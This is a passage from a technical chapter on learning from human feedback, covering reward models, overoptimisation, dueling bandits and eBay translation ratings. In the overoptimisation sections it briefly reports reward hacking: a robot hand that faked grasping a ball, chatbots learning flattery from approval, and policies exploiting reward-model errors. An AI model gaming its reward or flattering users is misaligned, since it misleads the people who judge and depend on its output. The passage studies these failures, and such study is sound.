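The researchers judged a summary by how faithfully it conveyed the post to someone who would read only the summary. In earlier work, labellers had approved summaries that the researchers considered poor, so this time the team gave detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and monitored agreement. On a sample of comparisons, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The labellers' judgements are more considered than clicks, but they reflect the researchers' standard, and the labellers themselves did not need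 the summaries.

Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to those written by the original posters 61% of the time. For a model about ten times larger that had learned only by imitation, the figure was 43%. Part of the improvement came from writing longer summaries, which tend to cover more of the post. Correcting for length reduced the preference for the feedback-trained models by about 5%, but the 6.7-billion-parameter version still won about 65% of its comparisons.

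### From choices to scores

Under the Bradley–Terry model from the first section, the scores $r(x,a)$ and $r(x,b)$ give the probability that people prefer action $a$ to action $b$ in context $x$:

$$P(a \succ b \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,a)}}{e^{r(x,a)}+e^{r(x,b)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,a)-r(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. Maximum likelihood finds the scores that make the observed choices most probable, which is the same as minimising the loss

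$$L(\theta)=-\sum_i \ln \sigma\big(r_\theta(x_i,y_i^{+})-r_\theta(x_i,y_i^{-})\big),$$

where $y_i^{+}$ is the summary that the labeller chose in comparison $i$, $y_i^{-}$ is the one they rejected, and $\theta$ stands for the reward model's parameters. A choice to which the model gave a probability of 80% adds 0.22 to the loss, and one to which it gave 20% adds 1.61.

Suppose labellers prefer summary A to summary B in 8 of 10 choices, and B to C in 6 of 10. If $g$ is the gap between the scores of A and B, their 10 comparisons contribute $-8\ln\sigma(g)-2\ln\sigma(-g)$ to the loss. This is smallest when $\sigma(g)=0.8$, so $g=\ln(0.8/0.2)=\ln 4$, about 1.39. Similarly, the gap between B and C is $\ln(0.6/0.4)=\ln 1.5$, about 0.41. A therefore scores $\ln 4+\ln 1.5=\ln 6$ higher than C, and the model predicts that labellers would prefer A to C about 86% of the time ($\sigma(\ln 6)=6/7$), although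 none of them compared the two.

That prediction can be wrong. If labellers did compare A with C ten times and split evenly, no set of scores would match all three results. The best fit would predict that A beats B 67% of the time, A beats C 63% of the time and B beats C only 47% of the time. It would rank C above B, although labellers chose B over C in six of ten comparisons.

In practice, a neural network produces the scores, so a choice about one post affects the scores for many others. The reward models trained on Reddit posts could also predict choices between summaries of news articles, which they had not seen in training. The larger model agreed with labellers on 66.5% of these comparisons, almost as often as labellers agreed with one another (66.9%). On Reddit posts, doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1%, and doubling its size raised it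 by about 1.8%.

Labellers can also rank several responses at once. For InstructGPT, OpenAI split each ranking into pairs and fitted the reward model to them as separate comparisons. Zhu and colleagues prove that fitting the whole ranking uses the data more efficiently.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

The scores in the example could be 1.79, 0.41 and 0, or they could be −8.21, −9.59 and −10. Both sets predict the same choices because the gaps between scores are the same. Adding a constant to every score in one context changes no comparison, so we can't tell from comparisons whether any option is good enough to use. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the summaries people wrote for their own posts averaged zero. This fixes one constant for the whole dataset, but we still can't tell from the comparisons whether a score of 2 on one post means a better summary than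 a score of 1 on another.

More data does not solve this problem. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) studies a safety test that lets a learner explore only while its total reward is provably close to that of a trusted policy. The test works with numerical rewards, but with comparisons the learner may never be able to prove that its options are good enough, and its regret can then grow in proportion to the number of rounds. One alternative is to collect feedback with an absolute meaning. For example, a code assistant can give "show nothing" a reward of its own.

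Comparisons also provide little information about the size of a large gap. The last column of the table below shows how much information a comparison provides about the gap, relative to a comparison between equally good options. This amount is proportional to the slope of $\sigma$, which equals the win rate times the loss rate.

| Score gap | Win rate of the better option | Expected losses in 1,000 comparisons | Information per comparison |
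|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 500 | 100% |
| 1.39 | 80% | 200 | 64% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 7 | 2.7% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.3 | 0.13% |

Telling a score gap of 5 from a gap of 8 would take hundreds of comparisons with nearly identical results. If one option wins every time, the likelihood keeps rising as the gap grows, so maximum likelihood has no finite solution unless the designer limits the scores. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) call this effect saturation in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*. Many theoretical guarantees for learning from comparisons contain a factor that grows exponentially with the largest possible gap.

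### Keeping the policy near its starting point

Stiennon and colleagues did not train the policy on the reward model's score alone. They subtracted a penalty for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_0$:

$$R(x,y)=r_\theta(x,y)-\lambda\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}.$$

If the new policy $\pi$ writes a summary 20 times as often as the starting policy did, the reward for that summary falls by $\lambda\ln 20$, or about $3\lambda$. The average logarithm of this ratio over the summaries that the new policy writes is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure, here in nats, of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

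The penalty has two purposes. It encourages the policy to keep producing varied summaries instead of settling on one kind, and it keeps the summaries similar to those on which the reward model was trained. The policy that maximises the average of $R$ has a simple form:

$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r_\theta(x,y)/\lambda}.$$

If the starting policy wrote summaries A, B and C equally often, the new policy would write A 71% of the time with $\lambda=1$ and 92% of the time with $\lambda=0.5$. A constant added to every score for a post cancels out of this formula, so the missing absolute level does not affect which summaries the policy writes. However, the comparisons barely distinguish a score lead of 5 from a lead of 8, and that uncertainty can change which summary the policy writes more often. With $\lambda=1$, a summary that starts out 1,000 times rarer than its rival needs a lead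 of about 6.9 to become the more common one, so a lead of 8 is enough but a lead of 5 is not.

The penalty can keep a model's text natural, but it can't correct a reward that favors the wrong output. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), a related paper, describes a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. This would normally have produced incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model learned to write natural-sounding text with negative sentiment.

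### When higher scores mean worse summaries

Overoptimisation happens when a policy optimises a learned score so hard that true quality falls. To test for it, Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies against an early version of their reward model, using KL penalties of different strengths, and asked labellers to compare the results with summaries Reddit users had written of their own posts. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With stronger optimisation, labellers preferred the policies' summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually the summaries got worse as their scores rose.

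Length is one weakness of the reward model that a policy could exploit. The researchers asked labellers to improve summaries with small edits, then checked whether other people and the reward model favoured the edited versions. When the edit made a summary shorter, people favoured it 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model favoured it only 62.6% of the time. The learned reward was still better than ROUGE, the automatic measure it replaced, which counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a reference summary. ROUGE also led to overoptimisation, and quality peaked earlier and at a much lower level.

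Measuring this decline in detail would take a very large number of human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a large "gold" reward model whose scores they treated as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller proxy reward models on the labels. They then optimised against each proxy and recorded how the gold score changed.

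They used two methods of optimisation. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ responses and the system keeps the one with the highest proxy score. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold scores follow

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d),$$

where $\alpha$ mainly sets the early gain and $\beta$ the later loss. Each method has its own values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With invented values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, the peak is at $d=2.5$, or 6.25 nats, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 responses. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using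 data for up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Gao and colleagues offer two main explanations for the gap between the scores. The first is noise. If half of the variation in proxy scores is random error, a response that scores two points above average has a true score only one point above average, under simple assumptions. This kind of noise slows progress, but it can't make the gold score fall. The second explanation, which they think is the main cause of the decline, is that optimisation produces responses unlike those in the training data. A reward model may learn that longer answers are better because this was true throughout its training data, and then give high scores to answers that are far too long.

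Larger reward models were more robust. Larger policies started from a higher level but did not overoptimise more. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. The KL penalty helped less than expected. At any given distance from the starting policy, the gold score was about the same with or without it, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

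Collecting new labels during training should help, because the reward model learns about the policy's current responses. If the policy covers the same total distance in $k$ stages, with a new reward model for each, the formula predicts an extra gain of $\beta d\ln k$. This assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same across stages, which the experiments did not test.

The experiments also leave out the possibility that human judges are wrong about what they want, because they only measure how far a proxy departs from the gold model that labelled its data. Gao and colleagues mention a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as though it was grasping a ball. A perfect model of those judgements would still have rewarded the hand for appearing to grasp it. Chatbots that learn flattery from users' approval have a similar fault.

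### How much optimisation the data can support

Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons, but they overoptimise too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits results from these methods, with about half the error of a quadratic curve. It measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's output to a human answer. Correcting for length during training did not prevent the decline in quality.

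Gao and colleagues found no clear rule for how the curves depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, they prove in a simplified model that the average gain in true quality is at most

$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of quality among responses and $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The model assumes that quality follows a bell curve. The best of $m$ random draws from a bell curve is on average no more than $\sqrt{2\ln m}$ standard deviations above the mean, which is 3.7 for a thousand draws and 5.3 for a million. $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ responses, so the data can't support a better choice than the best of those. A limit of $K$ nats restricts the policy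 in a similar way, to roughly the best of $e^K$ draws.

The amount of optimisation, $K$, should increase with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, $M$. With ten times as many comparisons, $K$ should rise by only about 2.3 nats. Beyond that point, the policy mostly exploits errors in the reward model.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and measured the highest gold score each could reach. Gains rose very slowly with more data, and the $\sqrt{\ln M}$ curve explained 95% to 99% of the variation. Curves based on $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ fitted much worse. The evidence for the square root itself is weaker, because for the smallest proxy a curve based on plain $\ln M$ fitted almost as well, and slightly better when the labels contained realistic noise.

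The experiment also used the gold scores to find the best stopping point, which a developer without a gold model can't do. It didn't involve human judges or update the policy's weights, and the paper leaves both for future work.

### Pessimism about unfamiliar responses

A policy that picks the response with the highest score tends to choose responses whose scores are too high by chance. Suppose labellers compare response A with response B 1,000 times and A wins 800. They compare response C with B once, and C wins. Maximum likelihood puts A ahead of B by $\ln 4$ but sets no upper limit on C's lead over B, so the policy would choose C because of a single judgement. Another 1,000 comparisons between A and B would not change this.

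Zhu and colleagues prove that the problem can persist at any sample size. Their analysis assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the prompt and response. As data accumulates, the estimated weights approach the true ones only for the kinds of difference that the comparisons cover. For any number of comparisons, there is a case in which the policy with the highest estimated score falls at least 0.1 short of the best policy on average.

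They solve this with a pessimistic algorithm, which finds the range of scores consistent with the data and judges each policy by the low end of its range. C's range is very wide after one comparison, so its low end is poor and the algorithm chooses A. With this change, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ comparisons, so four times as much data halves it. The guarantee requires the data to cover good responses. If labellers have never seen anything like the best response, a pessimistic policy won't choose it.

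The upper confidence bounds in the first section instead add a bonus for uncertainty, which suits a system that can learn from its mistakes. A news site that shows a doubtful article soon finds out whether readers click on it, but a policy trained on a fixed dataset receives no correction. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty already provides some pessimism, because it keeps the policy close to familiar responses. The penalty is a rough substitute because it depends on how likely the starting policy is to write a response, and the reward model's estimates may be uncertain for some common responses and precise for some rare ones.

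### Choosing what to compare

Stiennon and colleagues sent labellers large batches of comparisons and retrained their models between batches. In the online version, the system chooses each comparison using what it has learned so far. *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) treats the whole process of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as a contextual bandit with two stages, training and deployment. During training, the system may work with a fixed dataset or choose both the prompts and the responses for labellers to compare. During deployment, users supply the prompts, and the system has to give good answers while it continues to learn.

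Because each response now has a score, regret can measure lost quality directly. If the system shows responses $a$ and $b$ when $a^*$ is the best one available, Deb and colleagues define the regret for that round as

$$r(x,a^*)-\tfrac12\big(r(x,a)+r(x,b)\big).$$

Showing summaries B and C from the earlier example would cost 1.79 − 0.20 = 1.59.

Refitting the reward model to all past comparisons after each new one becomes slow as the data grows. Li, Qian and colleagues replace the refit with a single small update:

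$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,H_t^{-1}\big(\sigma(z_t^\top\theta_t)-y_t\big)z_t.$$

Here $z_t$ is the difference between the two responses' features, and $y_t$ is 1 if the person chose the first response and 0 otherwise. The term in brackets is the prediction error. If the model gave the first response an 80% chance and it won, the error is 0.2 in size, and if it lost, the error is 0.8. The matrix $H_t$ makes the steps smaller in directions where the system already has a lot of evidence, and $\eta$ sets the overall step size. (A final step, omitted here, keeps the weights within a fixed range.)

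Each update takes the same time however many comparisons came before, and the system does not need to store old comparisons during deployment. Saturation also raises the bound on deployment regret less than in an earlier method, because the bound contains the square root of the saturation factor instead of the factor itself. For a largest gap of 5, this means about 12 instead of 150. Li, Qian and colleagues tested the method on Meta's language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a public dataset of preferences, and report that the results supported the theory. The theory covers only a linear reward on fixed features, which for a language model means learning the weights of the last layer.

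The choice of prompts also matters, because random selection may rarely find the prompts it needs when only a few reveal a certain aspect of people's preferences. Verma, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits*, cite a proof that choosing prompts uniformly at random can leave a shortfall in reward that never disappears. Their algorithm, Neural-ADB, finds the pair of responses whose difference past comparisons cover least and picks the prompt that pair belongs to. It then compares that prompt's response with the highest estimated score against a second one, chosen for a high score plus a bonus for uncertainty. A neural network estimates the scores, so the reward does not have to be linear. The shortfall on the worst prompt shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ comparisons, and tests on synthetic preference data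 supported the method.

Zhang and colleagues use a similar pairing to deal with saturation. They pair the current favourite with a response that has a high estimated score, but whose gap from the favourite differs widely between the reward functions that still fit the data. The main part of the regret then no longer contains the exponential factor, which affects only a part that grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds $T$. The result holds for general reward functions, whereas earlier work had removed the factor only for linear ones.

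An informative comparison can still make the user choose between two poor answers. Deb and colleagues therefore require the system to perform nearly as well as a trusted baseline, such as the policy it is replacing. They score each option by its probability of beating the best one available, which depends only on the difference in reward between the two. Suppose the baseline scores 0.4 in every round and the system may fall at most 10% below it. After 100 rounds, the scores of the better option in each pair must add up to at least 36.

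When the system can't be sure of meeting this limit, it has to show the baseline. The algorithm pairs the baseline with an uncertain alternative so that it can keep learning. Showing two copies of the baseline would be safe, but the user's choice between them would be random and provide no information. In simulations, the algorithms met the limit in every round, while versions without the constraint broke it early on in nearly all settings. The constraint added some regret. The limit counts only the better option in each pair, so users may still see one poor answer. The designer also needs to know roughly how good the baseline is.

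### Choosing when to ask

Human judgements are expensive, and many rounds don't need one. Seraj, Meng and Sylvain (2025), in *Contextual bandits with entropy-based human feedback*, let a system ask an expert only when its policy is uncertain. They measure uncertainty by entropy,

$$H(\pi)=-\sum_a\pi(a\mid x)\ln\pi(a\mid x),$$

which is high when the policy spreads its choices over many actions. With ten actions, a policy that gives each the same probability has an entropy of 2.3. One that gives 91% to a single action and 1% to each of the others has an entropy of 0.5. With a threshold of 1, only the first policy would ask for help. The designer has to find a suitable threshold by trial and error.

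In one version of this system, the expert names suitable actions and the system takes one of them. In the other, the system chooses an action itself and receives a penalty if the expert would not have recommended it. The expert does not compare options in either version. The experiments used three public datasets, Bibtex, Media Mill and Delicious, in which each item has several correct labels and the system earns a reward of 1 for choosing any of them. Simulated experts gave correct advice with a set probability. Seraj and colleagues report substantial improvements from few requests for advice, even when the advice was imperfect.

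Their regret bound shows the cost of bad advice. If the system asks in a share $p$ of $T$ rounds and the expert is right with probability $q$, one part of the bound is proportional to

$$\frac{pT(1-q)}{1-q+\ln T}.$$

This is zero for a perfect expert, but for one who is sometimes wrong it grows almost as fast as the number of rounds, because the system keeps querying the expert and always accepts the recommendation.

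Entropy also can't reveal a confident mistake. A policy strongly optimised against a faulty reward model may put nearly all its probability on one kind of bad response. Its entropy would then be low and would not trigger a request for help.

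## Star ratings and search behaviour as feedback on eBay translations

Unlike OpenAI's labellers, users of a commercial service have no detailed instructions and no chat room for questions. They also usually see only one output, so they have nothing to compare it with. In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) tested what a translation system could learn from such users on eBay. The star ratings were useless as a reward, but the words people typed into the search box helped a little.

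eBay translates the titles of English product listings into Spanish by machine. In bandit terms, the English title is the context and the Spanish translation is the action. The reward has to come from something the visitor does.

### What the stars measured

Visitors who moved the mouse over a translated title saw the English original and were asked to rate the translation on a five-star scale. The log held about 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles. The average rating was five stars for 58% of the titles.

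To check the ratings, three bilingual annotators scored 1,000 of the titles again, following written instructions. Their average scores had no correlation with the users' (−0.05). One title, for a packet of bean seeds, averaged 1 star from users and 4.66 from the annotators. However, the annotators' scores were a weak check on the ratings, because the annotators hardly agreed with one another. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.12, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Kreutzer and colleagues then gave three other annotators the easier task of saying whether they agreed with each of 2,000 user ratings. This group was more consistent (a kappa of 0.45) and accepted only 42.3% of the ratings, tending to accept high ones and reject low ones.

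The mismatch has several possible causes. The stars appeared on the product page, so a rating may have reflected the photograph, the product or how the purchase went. eBay hadn't told users what each number of stars meant. Even the experts found product titles hard to grade, because the titles are strings of keywords.

### Learning from a log without exploration

The log had another weakness. A commercial translation system shows its best guess every time, because the company does not want to give visitors worse translations for the sake of data. Each logged translation therefore had a propensity of one, and every alternative had a propensity of zero. Inverse propensity scoring then has nothing to correct, and its estimate of a new policy's value reduces to

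$$\hat V(\pi)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} r_t\,\pi(y_t\mid x_t),$$

where $y_t$ is the logged translation of title $x_t$. This is a poor quantity to maximise. Suppose the log holds two titles, whose translations earned rewards of 0.9 and 0.1. The sum is largest when the new policy gives both translations a probability of 1, so the policy copies the bad translation as faithfully as the good one.

Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging*, propose two corrections. The first divides each probability by the total for the whole log. If the policy gives the two translations probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the objective becomes

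$$\frac{0.9\,p_1+0.1\,p_2}{p_1+p_2}.$$

This is 0.5 when the probabilities are equal and approaches 0.9 as $p_2$ falls to zero, so the policy now scores higher by avoiding the bad translation. But the log still contains no information about what to write instead. The second correction supplies that information with a reward model, much as the doubly robust estimator does. In simulations, these methods improved translations by up to 2 points of BLEU, a standard 0-to-100 score of how closely a translation matches a human one.

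Kreutzer and colleagues applied both corrections to the star ratings. Adding up the probabilities for a whole log is impractical with a neural translation model, so they used the total for each small batch of titles. They started from a translation model trained without any product titles. They also ran a simulation that replaced the stars with a computed score based on a human translation of each title.

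| Training | BLEU with users' stars | BLEU with simulated feedback |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 28.4 | 28.4 |
| Batch correction | 28.2 | 30.2 |
| Batch correction, with the feedback shuffled among titles | 28.2 | 28.2 |
| Batch correction and reward model | 28.4 | 31.1 |

The model learned no more from the real star ratings than from the same ratings shuffled at random. With clean feedback, the same methods worked without any exploration. One likely reason is that titles share words, so the model could compare a good translation of "drill" in one title with a bad one in another, which no single title allowed. In the simulation, a learner that tried out its own translations and received a score for each reached 31.8, only slightly more than the best result from the log. The unreliable ratings therefore limited learning much more than the lack of exploration did, although the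 comparison isn't exact, because a different system produced the logged translations in the simulation.

The reward model fitted to the star ratings also led to overoptimisation. Training against it raised the estimated user rating from 53.93 by 1.49 points, but the edits needed to correct the translations rose from about 58 to 64 per hundred words. The reward model gave high scores to translations with serious faults.

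Training worked better when it ignored the star ratings. When the model imitated all of eBay's logged translations, BLEU rose to 34.5. Using only five-star titles gave 34.4, and a random selection of the same size gave 34.2. The three scores did not differ significantly. The model benefited from seeing product titles, regardless of how users rated them.

### Rewarding the words that buyers use

Search provided a different kind of feedback. When someone types a query in Spanish, eBay translates it into English, finds matching products and shows their titles in Spanish. If the person clicks a title, eBay logs the title and the query. Kreutzer and colleagues discarded records in which the query translation or the search had probably gone wrong, which left 164,065 records, or 15% of the total.

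The reward was the share of the query's words that appeared in the translated title. For example, someone searched for "candado bicicleta" (bicycle lock) and clicked a title that used "cerradura" for "lock". Only one of the two query words appeared in the title, so the translation scored 0.5. The click shows that the product was relevant, and "candado" is the word this buyer would have used for the lock.

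A model trained on this reward alone would learn to output only the query words, a simple form of reward hacking. So the researchers combined the reward with imitation of the logged translations.

| Training | BLEU | Query words found in the title |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 28.4 | 46.0% |
| Imitation of clicked titles | 34.4 | 63.2% |
| Imitation and query-word reward | 34.5 | 68.1% |

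Imitation accounts for almost all of the gain in BLEU. The query-word reward added only 0.1 points, although it also reduced the edits needed by about one per hundred words. The gain in query words is larger, but it is weak evidence of better translations because the model was trained to increase this measure. Some titles improved and others got worse. For a set of make-up brushes, the model learned the buyers' word "brochas", but it translated the cosmetic "foundation" as "fundación", the word for a charitable foundation. All the tests were offline, so they don't show whether buyers found products more easily.

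### Ratings and comparisons of the same translations

The star ratings may have failed because of a problem with ratings in general or only with eBay's. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) examined this under controlled conditions in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*. They used 400 German sentences from TED talks, each with two English translations. Sixteen university students rated the 800 translations one at a time on a five-point scale, and 14 others saw them in pairs and chose the better one or stated no preference. Some items appeared twice to test whether each rater judged them the same way both times.

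The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. They also standardised the ratings by subtracting each rater's average and dividing by that rater's standard deviation. If one person rates three translations 3, 4 and 5 and a stricter person rates them 1, 2 and 3, their standardised ratings are identical.

| | Raw ratings | Standardised ratings | Comparisons |
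|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Raters' agreement with themselves | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Agreement between the most consistent raters | – | 0.51 (8 people) | 0.39 (5 people) |
| Gain in BLEU after training | – | 1.1 | 0.8 |

People found comparisons slightly easier than ratings and were more self-consistent with them, but the difference in consistency was not statistically significant. Comparisons did not increase agreement between people. The researchers had chosen pairs with a large difference in quality, which should have favoured comparisons, but people still found it hard to choose between two equally bad translations. Comparisons also have no equivalent of standardisation, so a rater's personal habits stay in the data.

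Kreutzer and colleagues then fitted one reward model to the standardised ratings and another, of the Bradley–Terry type, to the comparisons. The ratings model ranked new translations more accurately, and training the translation system against it raised BLEU from 27.0 to 28.1, compared with 27.8 for the comparison model. Learning directly from the 800 logged ratings, without a reward model, reached only 27.5. The reward models also learned from 90,000 translations with automatically computed scores, so their gains did not come from the human data alone. Training on human translations of the talks would have raised BLEU by about 7 points.

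### A theory of when comparisons win

Many researchers nevertheless expect comparisons to be better. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, work out when this should be true for a learner with a fixed dataset. Earlier models treated a rating as the true reward plus a personal bias plus noise. If that bias favours the wrong action strongly enough, no amount of data can reveal the right one. Ji and colleagues use a more flexible model, in which the rating is

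$$\tilde r=h(r,\varepsilon),\qquad \bar h(r)=\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon[h(r,\varepsilon)].$$

Here $r$ is the true reward, $\varepsilon$ is random noise from a bell curve, $h$ is the way the person turns both into a rating, and $\bar h(r)$ is the average rating for an action of quality $r$. They make three assumptions:

1. The average rating always rises with the true reward, so people rank actions correctly on average.
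2. The noise is symmetric around the average rating. It may be larger for some actions than for others, and extreme values may be more common than under a bell curve.
3. The distortion is not too abrupt. This is a technical condition for the proofs.

The main example is $\bar h(r)=r^2$, with rewards between 0 and 1. Two actions worth 0.1 and 0.2 then receive average ratings of 0.01 and 0.04, so the gap shrinks from 0.1 to 0.03 and is harder to detect. After $n$ ratings, the error in an average rating is roughly $1/\sqrt n$. A learner can't distinguish an action worth nothing from one whose squared reward is smaller than that error, so the learner's shortfall in true reward is about $n^{-1/4}$. With 10,000 ratings, this shortfall is 0.1 (ignoring constants), and halving it requires 16 times as much data.

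For comparisons, Ji and colleagues assume that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with the true rewards. The pessimistic algorithm from the previous section then has a shortfall that shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt n$, which is faster than $n^{-1/4}$. They also prove that pessimism can fail with ratings. If extreme ratings are common, an action with few ratings can get a high average by luck, and a penalty based only on the variance may be too small to correct it. This matters less for star ratings, because they are capped at five.

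This comparison gives the ratings a bias and the comparisons none. Ji and colleagues therefore also analyse the case in which people compare actions by their distorted values $\bar h(r)$. For two actions whose average ratings lie between 0 and 1, they prove that

$$\frac{n_{\text{rate}}}{n_{\text{pref}}}<0.25\,\sigma^2,$$

where $n_{\text{rate}}$ and $n_{\text{pref}}$ are the numbers of ratings and comparisons needed to find the better action, and $\sigma^2$ measures the noise in the ratings. Ratings need less data whenever $\sigma^2$ is 4 or less, which allows for noise with a standard deviation twice the width of the scale. The advantage of comparisons has disappeared.

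The key assumption is therefore that people are less biased and less noisy when comparing than when rating. Ji and colleagues consider this reasonable because comparisons have worked well in practice, for example in training InstructGPT, but they do not measure it. In the TED experiment, the two kinds of feedback were about equally reliable and ratings gave the better result, as the theory predicts for equal bias and noise. Standardising the ratings also helped, whereas the theory assumes that the learner uses raw ratings.

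The eBay ratings seem to break the first assumption, since they didn't rise with quality as the experts judged it. More data can't fix this. Comparisons might have worked better, because two translations of the same title share a photograph, a product and a seller, so none of these would favour either translation. But eBay showed only one translation of each title, so the experiment couldn't test this.

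### Ratings and comparisons since 2024

*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) reports reliability close to the TED result. Professional translators judged the same translations in three ways. When they marked the errors in one translation at a time, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.22 for Chinese to English and 0.23 for English to German. Choosing the better of two translations raised it only to 0.24 for both. Marking errors in two translations side by side gave the highest agreement, at 0.25 and 0.36. Seeing both versions helped the translators notice the same error in each, but simply choosing between them discarded most of that detail. Choosing was about a third cheaper than marking errors one translation at a time.

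For language models, the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes training on rankings as the common practice. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) compared ratings with rankings directly by collecting both for the same prompts and responses. On RewardBench, a test of whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses, the best model trained on ratings scored 93.0%. Models trained on comparisons scored 91.5%, or 92.7% when the training gave more weight to strong preferences. A model trained first on ratings and then on weighted comparisons reached 93.7%. The two kinds of data were partly complementary, since annotators still consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of cases where both had the same helpfulness rating.

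Filtering affected reliability more than the format did. Agreement on the comparisons rose from 0.49 to 0.88 (weighted Cohen's kappa) after Wang and colleagues removed outlying judgements and unclear cases. Part of that rise is automatic, because removing disagreements increases agreement.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, object to comparisons for a different reason, which is that they don't record how much better one answer is than another. A model that fixes spelling on two prompts might win more comparisons than a model that corrects dangerous medical advice on one, although the medical correction matters far more. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm that uses only comparisons can always find the best model when improving some answers makes others worse. Ji and colleagues' theory avoids this problem because its learner can choose the best action in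 each context separately.

Whitfill and Slocum's solution is to ask labellers how much money an improvement would be worth. They collected more than 25,000 such judgements from five labellers, who took roughly 6–10% longer than for plain comparisons. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on comparisons alone. This test favoured the first model, which was trained on the quantity it had to predict, but Whitfill and Slocum report that it also did better on separate benchmarks. The labellers did not have to pay the amounts they stated.

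### Feedback from people using chatbots

Feedback from users of language models has some of the same faults as eBay's stars, and it is also scarce. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) found thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings on only 0.6% of turns in a chat tool for programmers. Users may also react to something other than the quality of the answer. *WildReward* (2026), which trains reward models on users' reactions in real conversations, notes that people often respond negatively when a chatbot correctly refuses a request. Correcting about 572 such labels significantly improved the reward models' results on safety tests.

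Written replies can hold more information than a score, as eBay's search queries did. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that most negative replies followed an unsatisfactory answer. Training on this feedback improved results on MTBench but not on a harder benchmark, and the paper describes the signal as noisy.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the evaluation is at fault. They asked language models to revise flawed answers with and without the user's feedback. On 1,000 examples from real conversations, a large model fixed 89% of the problems with feedback and 70% without it, while a small model fixed 53% and 26%. Another language model then chose between the two revisions without seeing the feedback. When only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem, this judge preferred it just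 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one.

If this is right, earlier studies that relied on such judges may have undervalued user feedback. The evidence is weaker for real conversations than for errors the researchers planted. A language model also decided whether each problem had been fixed, and its agreement with human checks (Cohen's kappa) was 0.81 on planted errors but only 0.24 on real feedback. The experiment used feedback to revise individual answers, which is easier than training a policy on it. The researchers had first filtered out about half of the feedback because it reflected one user's wishes, such as a request for a vegan version of a recipe.

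## Image recommendations that infer satisfaction from clicks, likes and dislikes

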